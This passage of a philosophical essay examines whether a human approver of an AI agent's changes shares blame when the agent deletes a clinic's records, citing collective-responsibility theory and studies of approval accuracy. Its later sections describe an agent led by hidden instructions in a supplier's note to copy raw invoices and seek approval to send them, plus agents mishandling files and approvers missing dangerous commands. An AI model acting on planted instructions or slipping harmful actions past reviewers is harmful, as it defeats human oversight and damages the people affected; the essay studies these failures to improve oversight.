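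The duty is also much weaker if nobody did wrong. Goodin and Barry would be less strict with the son if a clerk's honest mistake had got him into Harvard. The strength of the duty in Mara's case therefore depends on whether her managers were at fault for setting the pace, and they probably were.

Philosophers who accept such debts disagree about what justifies them. *Is It Wrong to Benefit from Injustice?* distinguishes a duty to oppose injustice and reduce its effects, a duty to give up gains that a wrong produced, and a duty not to sustain the harm to its victims. If Mara's company has plenty of money to restore the records, keeping her bonus doesn't prolong the patients' loss, so the third duty wouldn't require her to give it up. The second would, because the bonus is still a gain from a wrong.

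### McGary on the benefits of membership

McGary's *Morality and Collective Liability* (1986) contains an argument that comes closer to blame. McGary was writing mainly about racial injustice in the United States, and asked how people could be liable for practices in which they took no direct part. One such practice was blockbusting, in which an estate agent sold a house in a white neighbourhood cheaply to a black family, expecting white residents to leave and planning to sell their homes to other black families at a large profit.

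Members of a powerful group may gain money from such practices, or only a sense of security from belonging. McGary doesn't think benefiting is enough to make someone liable. The person must have known about the practice, or should have known. She must also identify with those who engage in it or have failed to distance herself from it sufficiently, unless she stayed involved as part of a reasonable plan to prevent worse harm. He calls this "moral liability", but it involves more than owing money, because he thinks letting an injustice happen can itself be a serious enough fault.

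McGary's view applies to Mara fairly well. After a week she knew what the pace was like, and she kept claiming the bonus. She could not clear herself by returning the money while continuing to click at the same speed, because McGary says that distancing oneself usually takes direct action as well as refusing further gains. A complaint to her manager, or to the clients if the manager ignored it, might be enough. What she must do depends on her time, her influence and the risk to her. McGary (2018), in *Diversity, Collective Responsibility, and the Problem of Control*, added that a person's liability must be proportional to her ability to distance herself. A director who receives the same reports as Mara therefore has much more to answer for if he does nothing.

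Joel Feinberg was more cautious about holding whole groups liable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people accept collective liability where each member's well-being depends on everyone's, as in clans that live in harsh conditions. People at Mara's company don't depend on each other in this way, since the company could dismiss her and give her bonus to someone else.

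On McGary's account, the benefit helps to explain why Mara stayed silent, but she is liable because she knew and said nothing. If she had reported the pace in her first month and stopped claiming the bonus, she would not have been liable, even though she would still have been a member of the same company with the same salary.

### Employers who pay for their employees' mistakes

The law already links profiting from an activity with paying for the harm it causes. In many countries an employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently harm in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised those employees carefully. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a parked car on his round, the bakery pays for the damage. A common justification is that the bakery profits from sending out vans, so it should pay for the accidents they predictably cause. It can also buy insurance and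 add the cost to the price of bread.

Couto suggests a deep connection between strict liability, which makes people pay because they caused a harm, and the principle that beneficiaries should pay. Neither requires the person who pays to be at fault.

The employer's rule mostly moves the cost away from Mara. The company profits in the relevant sense because it keeps whatever is left after paying its staff. The bakery's driver earns the same wage whether or not his round makes money. Mara's bonus makes her slightly more like an owner, since she earns more when the company handles more requests, but she has no say in how many it accepts or how it reviews them. The rule also applies only if an employee was negligent. If Mara was as careful as anyone could be, the clinic would have to show that the managers were negligent or that the company broke its contract.

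### Whether the benefit was sought, avoidable and tied to the risk

Mara's colleague at the next desk spent the day on the florists and earns the same bonus. Comparing them both with Ravi shows which features of a benefit matter.

| | Mara | The colleague with the florists | Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $60 a shift | $60 a shift | Fewer angry calls |
| Did they seek it? | Yes, with a weekly claim | Yes, with a weekly claim | No |
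| Could they decline it? | Yes | Yes | Only by leaving |
| Did it come from hurried reviews? | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

If Mara spent a reasonable two minutes on each request, she would clear 240 in a shift and earn a bonus of $12. The other $48 of her bonus comes from working at a speed that made it likely she would miss something.

The case would be different if any of these answers changed. If the bonus arrived automatically, Mara would have a weaker duty of fair play, though she could still owe the money once she understood where it came from. If the company had cut her salary by $60 a shift when it introduced the bonus, she could hardly decline it, and the question would become whether people are responsible for gains they can't do without. If it paid her $60 for arriving on time, she would have sought the money and could refuse it, but the money would be unrelated to the clinic's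 loss.

The colleague's position is less clear, because nothing he approved harmed the clinic. He gained nothing from the wrong if it was the deletion, but he profited from it as much as Mara did if it was the practice of reviewing requests in 24 seconds. McGary's focus on practices favours the second description, which seems better here because it was luck that the clinic's request appeared on her screen and not his. Accepted benefit can therefore give him a share of the responsibility, which a signed form for his own approvals could not. However, he owes only money and perhaps a complaint about the pace.

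### A motive for not looking

Critics can accept all this and still say that benefiting from a harm never makes anyone to blame for it. Nobody blames the hedge's owner for the swapped note. If he keeps the money, people may blame him for that, but that is a separate, later fault. Goodin and Barry add that it doesn't matter whether the wrongdoer meant him to benefit, because receiving a gift doesn't make someone share the giver's bad intentions. Similarly, Mara may be greedy if she keeps her bonus after hearing about the clinic, but keeping it can't have helped cause the deletion of the records the week before.

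The best reply is that Mara knew about the bonus before she clicked. Spending ten minutes on a doubtful request would cost her $1.25, because she could have cleared 25 others in that time. If she skips the check for that reason, the money has affected how she did her job. McGary, following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, calls it "affected ignorance" when people choose not to learn what they can and should know. Someone who avoids finding out because it would cost her money can't use her ignorance as an excuse, so she may meet the knowledge condition even though she didn't know.

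This reply explains why the patients care about the bonus, but it treats the benefit as a motive for a fault rather than as a separate ground for blame. If two approvers skip a check they had time to make, one to earn a $1.25 bonus and the other because he is watching football, both are negligent, though the first may have the worse motive. A third approver makes the check but misses the problem. She isn't to blame, even though she earns the same bonus.

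Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, argue that even people who can't avoid a benefit do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to benefit from others' wrongdoing. Suppose Mara knows that the pace harms clients and counts on a year of bonuses to pay for a new kitchen. She may well be at fault for this even if she never approves a harmful request. But the fault lies in her plans, and the clinic would have lost its records even without them.

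The reply about motives applies more strongly to the people who designed the bonus. They paid Mara to spend less time on each request, then presented her review to clients as a safeguard. They could have measured how many errors she missed, which she could not easily do herself. If they did not measure this because slower reviews would have cost them money, they had a stronger motive than Mara to avoid finding out.

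### Dividing the cost

Suppose restoring the clinic's records costs $40,000, and for each request cleared, the company gains 95 cents and Mara gains five cents. Suppose also that she reviewed the request as well as she could, while her managers were at fault for the pace. There are several ways to divide the bill.

| Rule | Mara pays | The company pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
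| Shares in proportion to gains | $2,000 | $38,000 | $0 |
| Each gives up its gains from the hurry | $384 | $7,296 | $32,320 |
| Whoever was at fault pays everything | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |

Nobody would seriously defend equal shares here. Simmons argues that members of a scheme should carry its burdens in proportion to their benefits, which gives the second row. But $2,000 is more than Mara made from the hurrying that led to this loss. Hurrying earns her an extra $48 a shift, and a harmful request gets past her about every eight shifts, so she makes about $384 for each one. On Goodin and Barry's view, she could owe the clinic at most that amount, and only if the wrong was the hurrying. If the wrong was the deletion, she owes nothing, because she would have earned the same five cents for rejecting it.

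Several things could reduce the $384. Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who is unsure whether a gain came from a wrong might give up a share equal to the probability that it did. If there is a 30% chance that $100,000 came from a bribe, that person would give up $30,000. By that reasoning, if there is only a 30% chance that the pace caused the clinic's loss, Mara would owe about $115. They also allow that people deserve to keep what they earned by their own efforts. Mara had to make 960 additional decisions to earn the extra $48 a shift, which was tiring work, so her real gain was smaller than the amount on her payslip.

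In the third row, most of the bill goes unpaid, which shows why benefit can't be the only basis for compensation. Goodin and Barry would make the wrongdoer pay for the whole loss, regardless of what it gained. So if Mara's managers were at fault, the company owes the clinic $40,000 and can't reduce the bill by pointing to her bonus.

Goodin and Barry think that people should give up gains from a wrong even when the victim doesn't need the money, so Mara would have to give up her $384 even if the company paid in full. They think any surplus might go towards preventing similar wrongs. Butt requires people to give up such gains only if doing so helps to repair the harm, so on his view she could keep the money in that case. His answer seems fairer to someone who worked for the money and didn't set the pace. But it would not justify her in claiming the bonus again the following week, now that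 she knows hurrying can cause harm.

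## Practical necessity as a ground for sharing in the group's responsibility

Suppose the company cancels the bonus and withdraws the form. Its insurer now requires a licensed person to approve every change, and since Mara's colleagues left, she is the only one with a licence. She supports two children on her salary, and no other employer nearby needs an approver. She hasn't agreed to anything beyond her ordinary job and gains nothing from hurrying, but the agent can't edit any records without her.

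Anscombe thought that the state's authority rests on the need for the task it performs. Someone who extends this idea to an approver could mean any of three things:

- The group cannot act without this person's approval.
- This person has no workable way to stay out of what the group does.
- Our practices need someone to hold responsible, and she is available.

All three may be true of Mara, which makes them easy to confuse. A veto is a kind of power, so it may help to show that she meets the control condition. Having no way out is a lack of power and looks more like an excuse. The need for someone to hold responsible is a fact about other people, and it would be the same if she had no power at all.

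### What a veto adds

Because Mara is the only approver, the clinic would still have its records if she had rejected the request. Her approval was therefore a cause of the loss, even on the strictest test of causation. When she shared the queue, she could at least say that someone else would probably have approved the deletion if she had rejected it.

Being necessary to an outcome isn't enough to make someone blameworthy for it, though. Suppose the caretaker has the only key to the office. She could have prevented the deletion by staying in bed, but she had no way of knowing that, and her control over access to the office had nothing to do with what the agent proposed. Mara's veto differs from the caretaker's key only if she can use it selectively, blocking harmful changes and letting the others through. When a request is an obscure line of code and Mara has 24 seconds to review it, she is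 not much better placed than the caretaker.

A veto also makes a reviewer responsible for what she blocks. If she rejects a change that would have added an allergy warning to a patient's record, no colleague can approve it instead. She can't avoid responsibility by rejecting everything she doubts, because some of those rejections will also hurt people.

Her veto does give her one power she lacked as one approver among many, since the agent stops if she stops work. Her managers still set the pace, but they can't maintain it without her, so she has some control over how the company reviews changes in general. She may therefore share responsibility for the review practice as well as for the requests she approves, if she can bear the consequences of using this power.

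Consent and salary could not explain why Mara might share the company's responsibility while its cleaner doesn't. A better explanation is Collins's argument, in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, that if a group has a duty, each member has a duty to use her role, as appropriate, to help the group fulfil it. A lecturer whose university ought to sell its shares in oil companies should push for this from whatever position she has, even though her contract doesn't mention investments. For some members, the duty is only to check that there is nothing they need to do. Mara's company has a duty to keep its clients' records safe, and her role lets her do a great deal to help, while the cleaner's lets her do almost nothing.

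However, this gives Mara a duty to act, not a share of the responsibility for whatever the company does. If she uses her role as well as anyone could and the company still loses the records, she is not responsible for the loss.

### When either of two approvals is enough

Suppose the company licenses a second approver, Nadia. Every request goes to both women, and the agent may proceed as soon as either approves. One request plainly names the clinic's patient records, and both women approve it in the same second. Each can truthfully say that the records would have been lost even if she had rejected the request.

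If that excused Mara, it would excuse Nadia too, and nobody would be to blame for a deletion that two people knowingly approved. Each approval was sufficient for the deletion, so each helped to cause the loss by the test List suggests for votes. Mara could not have saved the records alone, but she and Nadia could have saved them together, and Mara could choose whether to be one of the people who destroyed them. If Mara had approved first and the agent had acted before Nadia looked, only Mara would have contributed. Nadia's readiness to approve the same request a minute later would be a reason to criticise her.

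The company's choice of rule also matters. Suppose each approver catches nine harmful requests out of ten, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Harmful requests that get through | What one approver can block |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10 in 100 | Anything |
| Two approvers, and both must approve | 1 in 100 | Anything |
| Two approvers, and either is enough | 19 in 100 | Nothing on her own |

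Under the last rule, hiring Nadia nearly doubles the risk, although clients may feel safer when they hear that two people review each change. In practice, the risks under the three rules would differ less, because a misleading description is likely to fool both women.

"She would have approved it anyway" has more force when resisting requires sacrifice and is hopeless. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) considers when other people's inaction excuses a member of a group. In his example of a towing company, the driver needn't hitch up a car if the owner has provided nowhere to tow it. But if none of the staff care about the job, and each does nothing because the others do nothing, one another's inaction can't excuse them all. Aas therefore proposes that a member who doesn't do her part escapes blame only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do theirs and is ready to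 act if that changes.

He illustrates this with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. They could assassinate him only together, and surveillance prevents them from making a plan. Each guard reasonably thinks that the others are decent and might join in, but isn't sure enough to risk starting. In fact, many of them would falter. Although no guard ever draws his sword, only those who would have joined an attempt have done what they owed.

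A guard who starts an attempt that fails will die horribly, whereas Mara can reject a request with one click. Her doubts about Nadia might excuse her from a long campaign against the company, but not from rejecting a request that she knows is harmful. She might also stay in the job because a replacement would be more careless, which can be a good reason to stay but not to approve the deletion.

Collins is stricter than Aas about members who think their part is pointless. If someone fails to rescue a drowning toddler because he reasonably but wrongly believes that he would drown too, Collins says, he has an excuse but hasn't done his duty. Similarly, a member who keeps quiet because she reasonably but wrongly believes that her objection would change nothing isn't to blame, but she still hasn't done her duty. After a group fails, its members may also have new duties, such as finding out what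 went wrong or changing the procedures, whether or not anyone was to blame.

### Conscripted soldiers and duress

If Mara can't leave, her position is more like that of a soldier who never chose to enlist. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses when it is permissible to kill soldiers in *Killing in War* (2009). According to Tadros, in *Duty and Liability*, McMahan thinks that a person is liable to defensive killing only if:

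1. the threat would wrongfully harm someone;
2. the person is responsible for creating it;
3. killing the person is necessary to avert it;
4. killing the person is a proportionate response.

None of these conditions requires the person to be blameworthy. A young man who fights in an unjust war because the army would otherwise imprison him may meet all four as he advances on a village. McMahan treats such pressure as an excuse that can reduce the soldier's blame, but that doesn't mean the villagers have to let him shoot them.

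Duress can justify an act as well as reduce the blame for it. A bank clerk who hands over the cash at gunpoint does the right thing, so she needs no excuse. Someone who kills a stranger because a gangster threatened to kill him has done something terrible, though we may blame him much less than an ordinary murderer. English law doesn't accept duress as a defence to murder. It also generally denies the defence to people who could safely have escaped or gone to the police, because they had another choice.

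Mara risks losing the income that supports her children. That risk may make it right for her to stay in the job, but it wouldn't justify knowingly approving the destruction of a clinic's records.

McMahan's conditions can also apply to harms much smaller than death. Suppose the clinic's technician notices the deletion halfway through and can stop it only by suspending Mara's licence, which will cost her a week's pay. The deletion is a wrongful threat, she is at least partly responsible for it, suspending her is the only way to stop it, and a week's pay matters less than the patients' records. She may be liable to this cost even if her circumstances excuse her from blame. But if the technician could disconnect the agent instead, suspending her would be unnecessary and would wrong her.

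Both people become liable through their actions, the soldier by advancing on a village and Mara by approving a deletion. Being unable to leave doesn't add to their liability, but it doesn't fully protect them from it.

It is hard to decide how much responsibility the second condition requires. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* describes the dilemma for soldiers. If a little responsibility is enough, almost every adult in a modern state is liable to be killed, because nearly everyone supports its wars by voting, paying taxes or working in related industries. If more is required, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable either. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a company, where a standard low enough to include Mara may also include the cleaner, and perhaps the clinic that paid for the service. The dilemma is less troubling when only a week's pay is at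 stake, because being liable to lose that requires much less responsibility than being liable to be killed.

### Citizens who cannot leave their state

Most people can't easily leave their country, and two philosophers have disagreed about what this means for their responsibility. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak argues that a state that has done wrong may pass the costs of repairing the wrong to its "intentional citizens", even those who aren't to blame. Intentional citizens willingly take part in the state and don't see their participation as forced on them. People who take part only because they have to, such as some oppressed minorities, are exempt. Pasternak would prefer to charge the people who are to blame, but expects this to be impractical in most real cases. She uses international surveys of how attached people feel to their countries to argue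 that intentional citizenship is common in many countries.

Holly Lawford-Smith takes a narrower view in *Not in Their Name* (2019), arguing that members are culpable for a group's actions only if the group is sufficiently organised as an agent. A government's officials may form such a group, but the general public doesn't. Officials in higher positions are more culpable than those below them. Ordinary citizens may be responsible in other ways, but she denies that electing a government to act for them makes them responsible.

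Separating liability from blame resolves part of this disagreement. Schwenkenbecher points out in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* that when states pay reparations, citizens bear the cost one way or another. Similarly, if Mara's company compensates the clinic, its employees may get no pay rises that year, however responsibility is assigned. But Pasternak and Lawford-Smith still disagree about who acts when a state acts, and so about why it would be fair for ordinary citizens to pay.

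For Pasternak, people who can't leave a group may still have to share its costs if they stay willingly. Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see, and who is willing to stay. Mara is like Locke's man if she would keep her job even with ten other offers. By Pasternak's reasoning, she may then have to share the company's costs, but not if she hates the job and would leave if she could.

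This makes much depend on Mara's feelings, which her employer can't easily check and which she may be unsure about. Her willingness may also be conditional. Suppose she is happy to work for a company whose reviews protect patients, and believes that hers is one until the records vanish. It isn't obvious that her willingness to take part in the company she thought she worked for extends to the real one.

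Lawford-Smith's account relies less on feelings. Mara's post in the company makes her more like a government official than an ordinary citizen, but the post is junior. Her licence makes her hard to replace but gives her no say in the company's goals. She could therefore be culpable, though much less so than the managers who set the pace.

People may also be able to leave a group while staying where they are. Lior Erez argues that people should be able to renounce their citizenship and go on living in the same country, since long-term residents can choose not to become citizens. Erez values this as a political act that cuts people's political ties to the state but leaves them members of the society. Mara might do something similar by telling the clients that her approvals don't guarantee safety and asking the company to stop advertising them as a guarantee. She would still be contributing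 to the changes she approves, but she would no longer be taking part in the company's false assurance.

### Holding a group responsible so that it becomes responsible

The remaining claim is that our practices depend on having someone to hold responsible. List and Pettit defend a version of it for groups by comparing them to children. Parents often treat a child as responsible before she fully is. They ask a five-year-old why she broke her brother's toy and expect her to apologise, partly because this helps her become someone who can answer for what she does. List and Pettit think we can sometimes hold groups responsible for the same reason.

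Suppose Mara's company is not yet capable of moral judgement in List's sense, but the clinic demands an explanation anyway, and its patients refuse to accept that the company is just a collection of employees. To have something to tell them, the directors might start reading complaints and appoint someone to review dangerous changes. A few years later, the company might be able to make moral judgements about its own conduct, and people could then properly blame it if it got them wrong.

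Pettit extends the idea to nations, which he considers only embryonic group agents. But treating a group as responsible in order to improve it doesn't show that it was responsible at the time. If the company had no capacity for moral judgement when it lost the records, its later improvement doesn't make blame for that loss fitting. The practice can also fail if the patients' blame teaches the directors only to write better apologies.

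The idea might help with a much larger group, the military-industrial complex, which is the network of armed forces, arms manufacturers and officials who buy from them. In *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor (2021) accepts that individuals will sometimes not be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He argues that assigning responsibilities to organisations within the complex, and to the complex as a whole, might fill the gap in responsibility or at least make it less harmful. If he is right, using autonomous weapons may be permissible in more cases than Sparrow's argument suggests.

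An arms company could plausibly be a group agent, but the whole complex of the army and its suppliers has no board that could admit a mistake. List and Pettit's approach suggests that governments might demand a joint explanation after each wrongful death, so that the army and its suppliers have to set up a body that can give one. Until that body exists, it is doubtful that the complex as a whole can be blamed. Taylor himself later doubted that collective responsibility could do much to fill the responsibility gaps that AI creates.

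None of this supports holding Mara responsible. She can already make moral judgements, so she doesn't need blame to develop that ability, and blaming her won't give her ten minutes to consider a doubtful request. If people blame her only because they need someone to blame, she is a scapegoat. Sparrow also thought that just conduct in war requires someone to hold responsible, as Schieman notes, but he took this as a reason not to use the weapons rather than a reason to pick someone. By the same reasoning, Mara's company would have to switch the agent off until somebody could properly answer for it.

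Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes six conditions for filling a gap by calling on someone to address the harm. If we consider Mara as the person to call on for the clinic's loss, the answers might be these:

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The circumstances threaten more than trivial harm | Yes |
| The gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise | Doubtful, since the company could have licensed more approvers |
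| Someone can address the harm | Partly, by rebuilding the records from old emails |
| Doing so would achieve a good that responsibility serves | Yes, such as repair or an explanation |
| There are reasons to call on a specific person | Yes, but better ones for calling on her managers |
| There is no other way to achieve that good | No, because the company can pay and explain |

Her case fails at least the last condition. And if the managers are at fault for the pace, there may be no gap to fill.

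### Duties that arise without consent

Necessity is more persuasive as a source of duties. Suppose a nurse rings at nine in the evening because a patient's record lacks an allergy warning, and Mara is the only person who can approve the correction. She never promised to be available at night, but if approving it would take two minutes, she ought to do it. Similarly, the only doctor on an aeroplane ought to help a passenger who collapses.

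Adamo explains how a group can place people under duties like this without their consent. Adamo defines delegation as authorising someone else to perform a task on one's behalf. People normally choose whether to delegate, but sometimes they must. If one child is drowning in a shallow pond, a strong adult should wade in and doesn't need a leader. If ten children are drowning and five bystanders have to coordinate to save them, the bystanders should let somebody direct them. Adamo claims more generally that people have a duty to delegate when a task is morally important and they can't accomplish it without outside coordination. A refusal then has no effect, as on Estlund's view.

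Because this duty lapses when the authority's plans are inadequate, it doesn't cover the 24-second reviews. But the company may have a good claim that Mara should follow its procedure for urgent corrections, because patients need them and someone has to decide which to handle first. Managers also remain responsible for work they hand to her. Adamo cites De Smet, Peeters and Sterckx, who argue that citizens remain responsible for what is done about climate change even when they delegate the problem to the state.

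The burning ferry case suggested that when people have a duty to help, there is no need to treat them as having agreed. Adamo answers the same objection by arguing that dissent gives delegation its force. A state may treat its citizens as having delegated until they object, much as some countries treat everyone as an organ donor until they opt out. But Adamo leaves the question of how citizens can effectively dissent for later work, and Mara faces the same difficulty, because the next request will appear on her screen even if she writes to her manager that she rejects the company's plan.

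Mara's case would be simpler to explain without pretending that she delegated anything. She should approve the allergy correction because a patient might die without it, and she is to blame if she ignores the nurse's call so that she can finish a film. This duty doesn't make her responsible for everything else the company does, any more than the doctor on the aeroplane becomes responsible for the airline's maintenance.

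### Whether necessity can both excuse and implicate

Critics may object that if Mara had no choice, she has an excuse, and that the same fact can't both excuse her and make her share the company's responsibility.

However, Mara and the company need each other. A wealthy surgeon who is the only person able to perform an operation has a great deal of power and can quit. A dishwasher with large debts can't quit, but the restaurant could quickly replace him. Mara has the surgeon's power and the dishwasher's lack of alternatives. Her power can add to her responsibility even though her lack of alternatives reduces it.

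The critics are right that being unable to leave doesn't by itself implicate her. But it excuses only what it forced her to do. She had to keep the job. Did she also have to work at that speed, approve requests she couldn't read, and say nothing about it? Without resigning, she might have been able to do several things:

- **Object.** She could tell the directors in writing that nobody can do the job safely. This costs little if they don't punish her for it.
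- **Hold back what she can't read.** If she set aside the 60 obscure requests each day, she would gain 24 minutes for the others, though she would have to watch for urgent ones.
- **Slow down.** At two minutes a request she would leave 960 waiting at the end of each shift. Her managers would notice the same day, and they couldn't replace her until someone else had a licence.
- **Report.** She could warn the clients, the insurer or whoever issued her licence.

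If she could reasonably have done any of these things but did none, her lack of alternatives doesn't fully excuse her. Her blame depends on what doing them would have achieved. She is partly to blame for the loss of the records if two minutes of checking would have been enough to spot the deletion, but only for going along with a dangerous practice if the request would still have looked harmless after an hour.

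Being indispensable makes it safer for Mara to object, but her employer may still dismiss her as soon as it has trained someone else, and clients may suffer while their changes wait. In *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, Buddeberg draws on Iris Marion Young, who thought that people who take part in unjust structures share a responsibility to change them even if they aren't to blame. Buddeberg describes a shared responsibility to examine whether the development and use of AI systems are just, and to question the rules that govern them. Mara can do that in less dramatic ways that don't risk her children's home, such as keeping a record of how many requests she can't understand and asking at each staff meeting what the company intends to do about them.

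Sometimes the critics' objection succeeds completely. Suppose Mara's right to live in the country depends on her job. She complained twice, and the licensing body never replied. When she slowed down for a day, her manager threatened to have her deported. She went back to spending 24 seconds on each request, stopped every harmful change she could recognise, and missed the one that deleted the records. She held the company's only veto but could not have used it better than she did. She isn't to blame for the loss or the practice. On Kiener's account she may still owe the patients an explanation, which would include her manager's threat.

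The company can't excuse itself by saying that Mara is indispensable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap created by military AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology, and warns leaders against using a machine's output as "moral insulation". Mara's company chose to let its other approvers leave without replacing them. If a licence takes six weeks to obtain and she has worked alone for two years, the directors had ample time to get another approver licensed. Because they didn't, she has a veto and nobody to share the queue with.

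The answer would be less favourable to Mara if she had helped make the company dependent on her. Suppose a year earlier a colleague wanted to apply for a licence, and Mara talked him out of it because she thought being the only approver would protect her job. She could still say that she can't afford to resign, but she couldn't blame the company's dependence on her entirely on others.

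## How much control people who approve agents' actions have

The calculations about Mara so far are based on her catching nine out of ten harmful requests. If real approvers do that well, people who hold the individual view can deal with most failures by asking why a particular person missed a particular request. If approvers catch very few however hard they try, most of them fail the control condition and are excused on the individual view. Blame would then have to fall on whoever designed their jobs, on the company as a group agent, or on nobody.

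A low catch rate doesn't prove that approvers lack control, though. A night watchman who sleeps through his shifts stops few burglars, but he could have stopped more if he had stayed awake. To judge how much control approvers have, we need to know why they miss things as well as how often.

### A test with 1,053 approvers

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, which takes less expertise than spotting a dangerous command.

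To test whether approvers notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the test was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check that blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible.

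| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a number Mara reaches in her first 20 minutes. If one request in a thousand is harmful and she catches 13.6% of those, she lets one through about once a shift rather than once every eight shifts.

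This test has several limitations. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files might look harder. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless command, which matters because someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the check is part of its product. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to click, but notes that it still misses 11% and would like more independent confirmation.

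The test's main limitation for judging blame is that it doesn't separate testers who never read the command from those who read it and didn't understand it. The commands were clearly dangerous and refusing took one click, so a tester who didn't look seems more like the sleeping watchman than like someone without control. But 86% of the paid professionals failed, so it is hard to insist that any reasonable person would have succeeded. Someone who holds the individual view can say that many of them were careless, but should also ask who set up a job that requires more care than most people give.

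Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved commands themselves, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include changes to a clinic's patient records.

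### What a second approver would add

A company might add a second approver and let either one stop a command. If each person misses 86.4% of dangerous commands, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864), so the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 25%. Matching the automated check would take 16 approvers. Late in a session, when each person catches 5%, two would catch just under 10%.

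Real pairs would probably do worse, because their misses wouldn't be independent. In Anthropic's figures, the check missed 116 commands. If the testers had caught those at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 17, but they caught six. Adding a person to the check would have raised its catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Two people looking at the same screen at the end of the same shift would probably miss some of the same things too, and each might take less care because the other is there. A company could do better by choosing people who notice different things, such as a database engineer and someone who used to run a clinic.

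### What the approver can see

Approvers may miss dangers that their screens don't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks normal to an approver who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

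Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
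| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With better information, people approved fewer than half as many harmful requests, though they also refused a few more harmless ones. Using the information took time, and Mara's 24 seconds would be just enough for the second screen, but not for the third or fourth. If her company gave her better information but kept the same pace, she might not have time to use it.

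The advantage of the fourth screen over the third is uncertain. After adjusting for other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the fourth screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

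Hossain's volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with the poorest screen. This is most likely because judging requests was their whole task and half of the requests were harmful. Mara sees a thousand requests for each harmful one, so Anthropic's figure probably better reflects how she would perform.

Uninformative requests also cause trouble outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command looked like a routine installation but ran a script that could have contained anything. Because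 the study only covers reports of mishandled files, it can't show how often review prevents harm. A user who turns off the requests gives up control she had, and her responsibility may trace back to that choice, whereas a user who gets a meaningless request never had much control over that action.

### Automation bias

People may also miss an error because a machine has indicated that everything is fine. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can insert errors deliberately. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians randomly assigned to get suggestions containing serious mistakes had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who got suggestions without errors. All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the chatbot.

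Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

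These radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, and the most experienced could rate four out of five correctly without bad advice. They had the knowledge they needed, but the bad advice seems to have stopped many of them from using it. This supports Devitt's claim that a system can degrade its operator's judgement, and it weakens the accusation that an operator could have seen the mistake.

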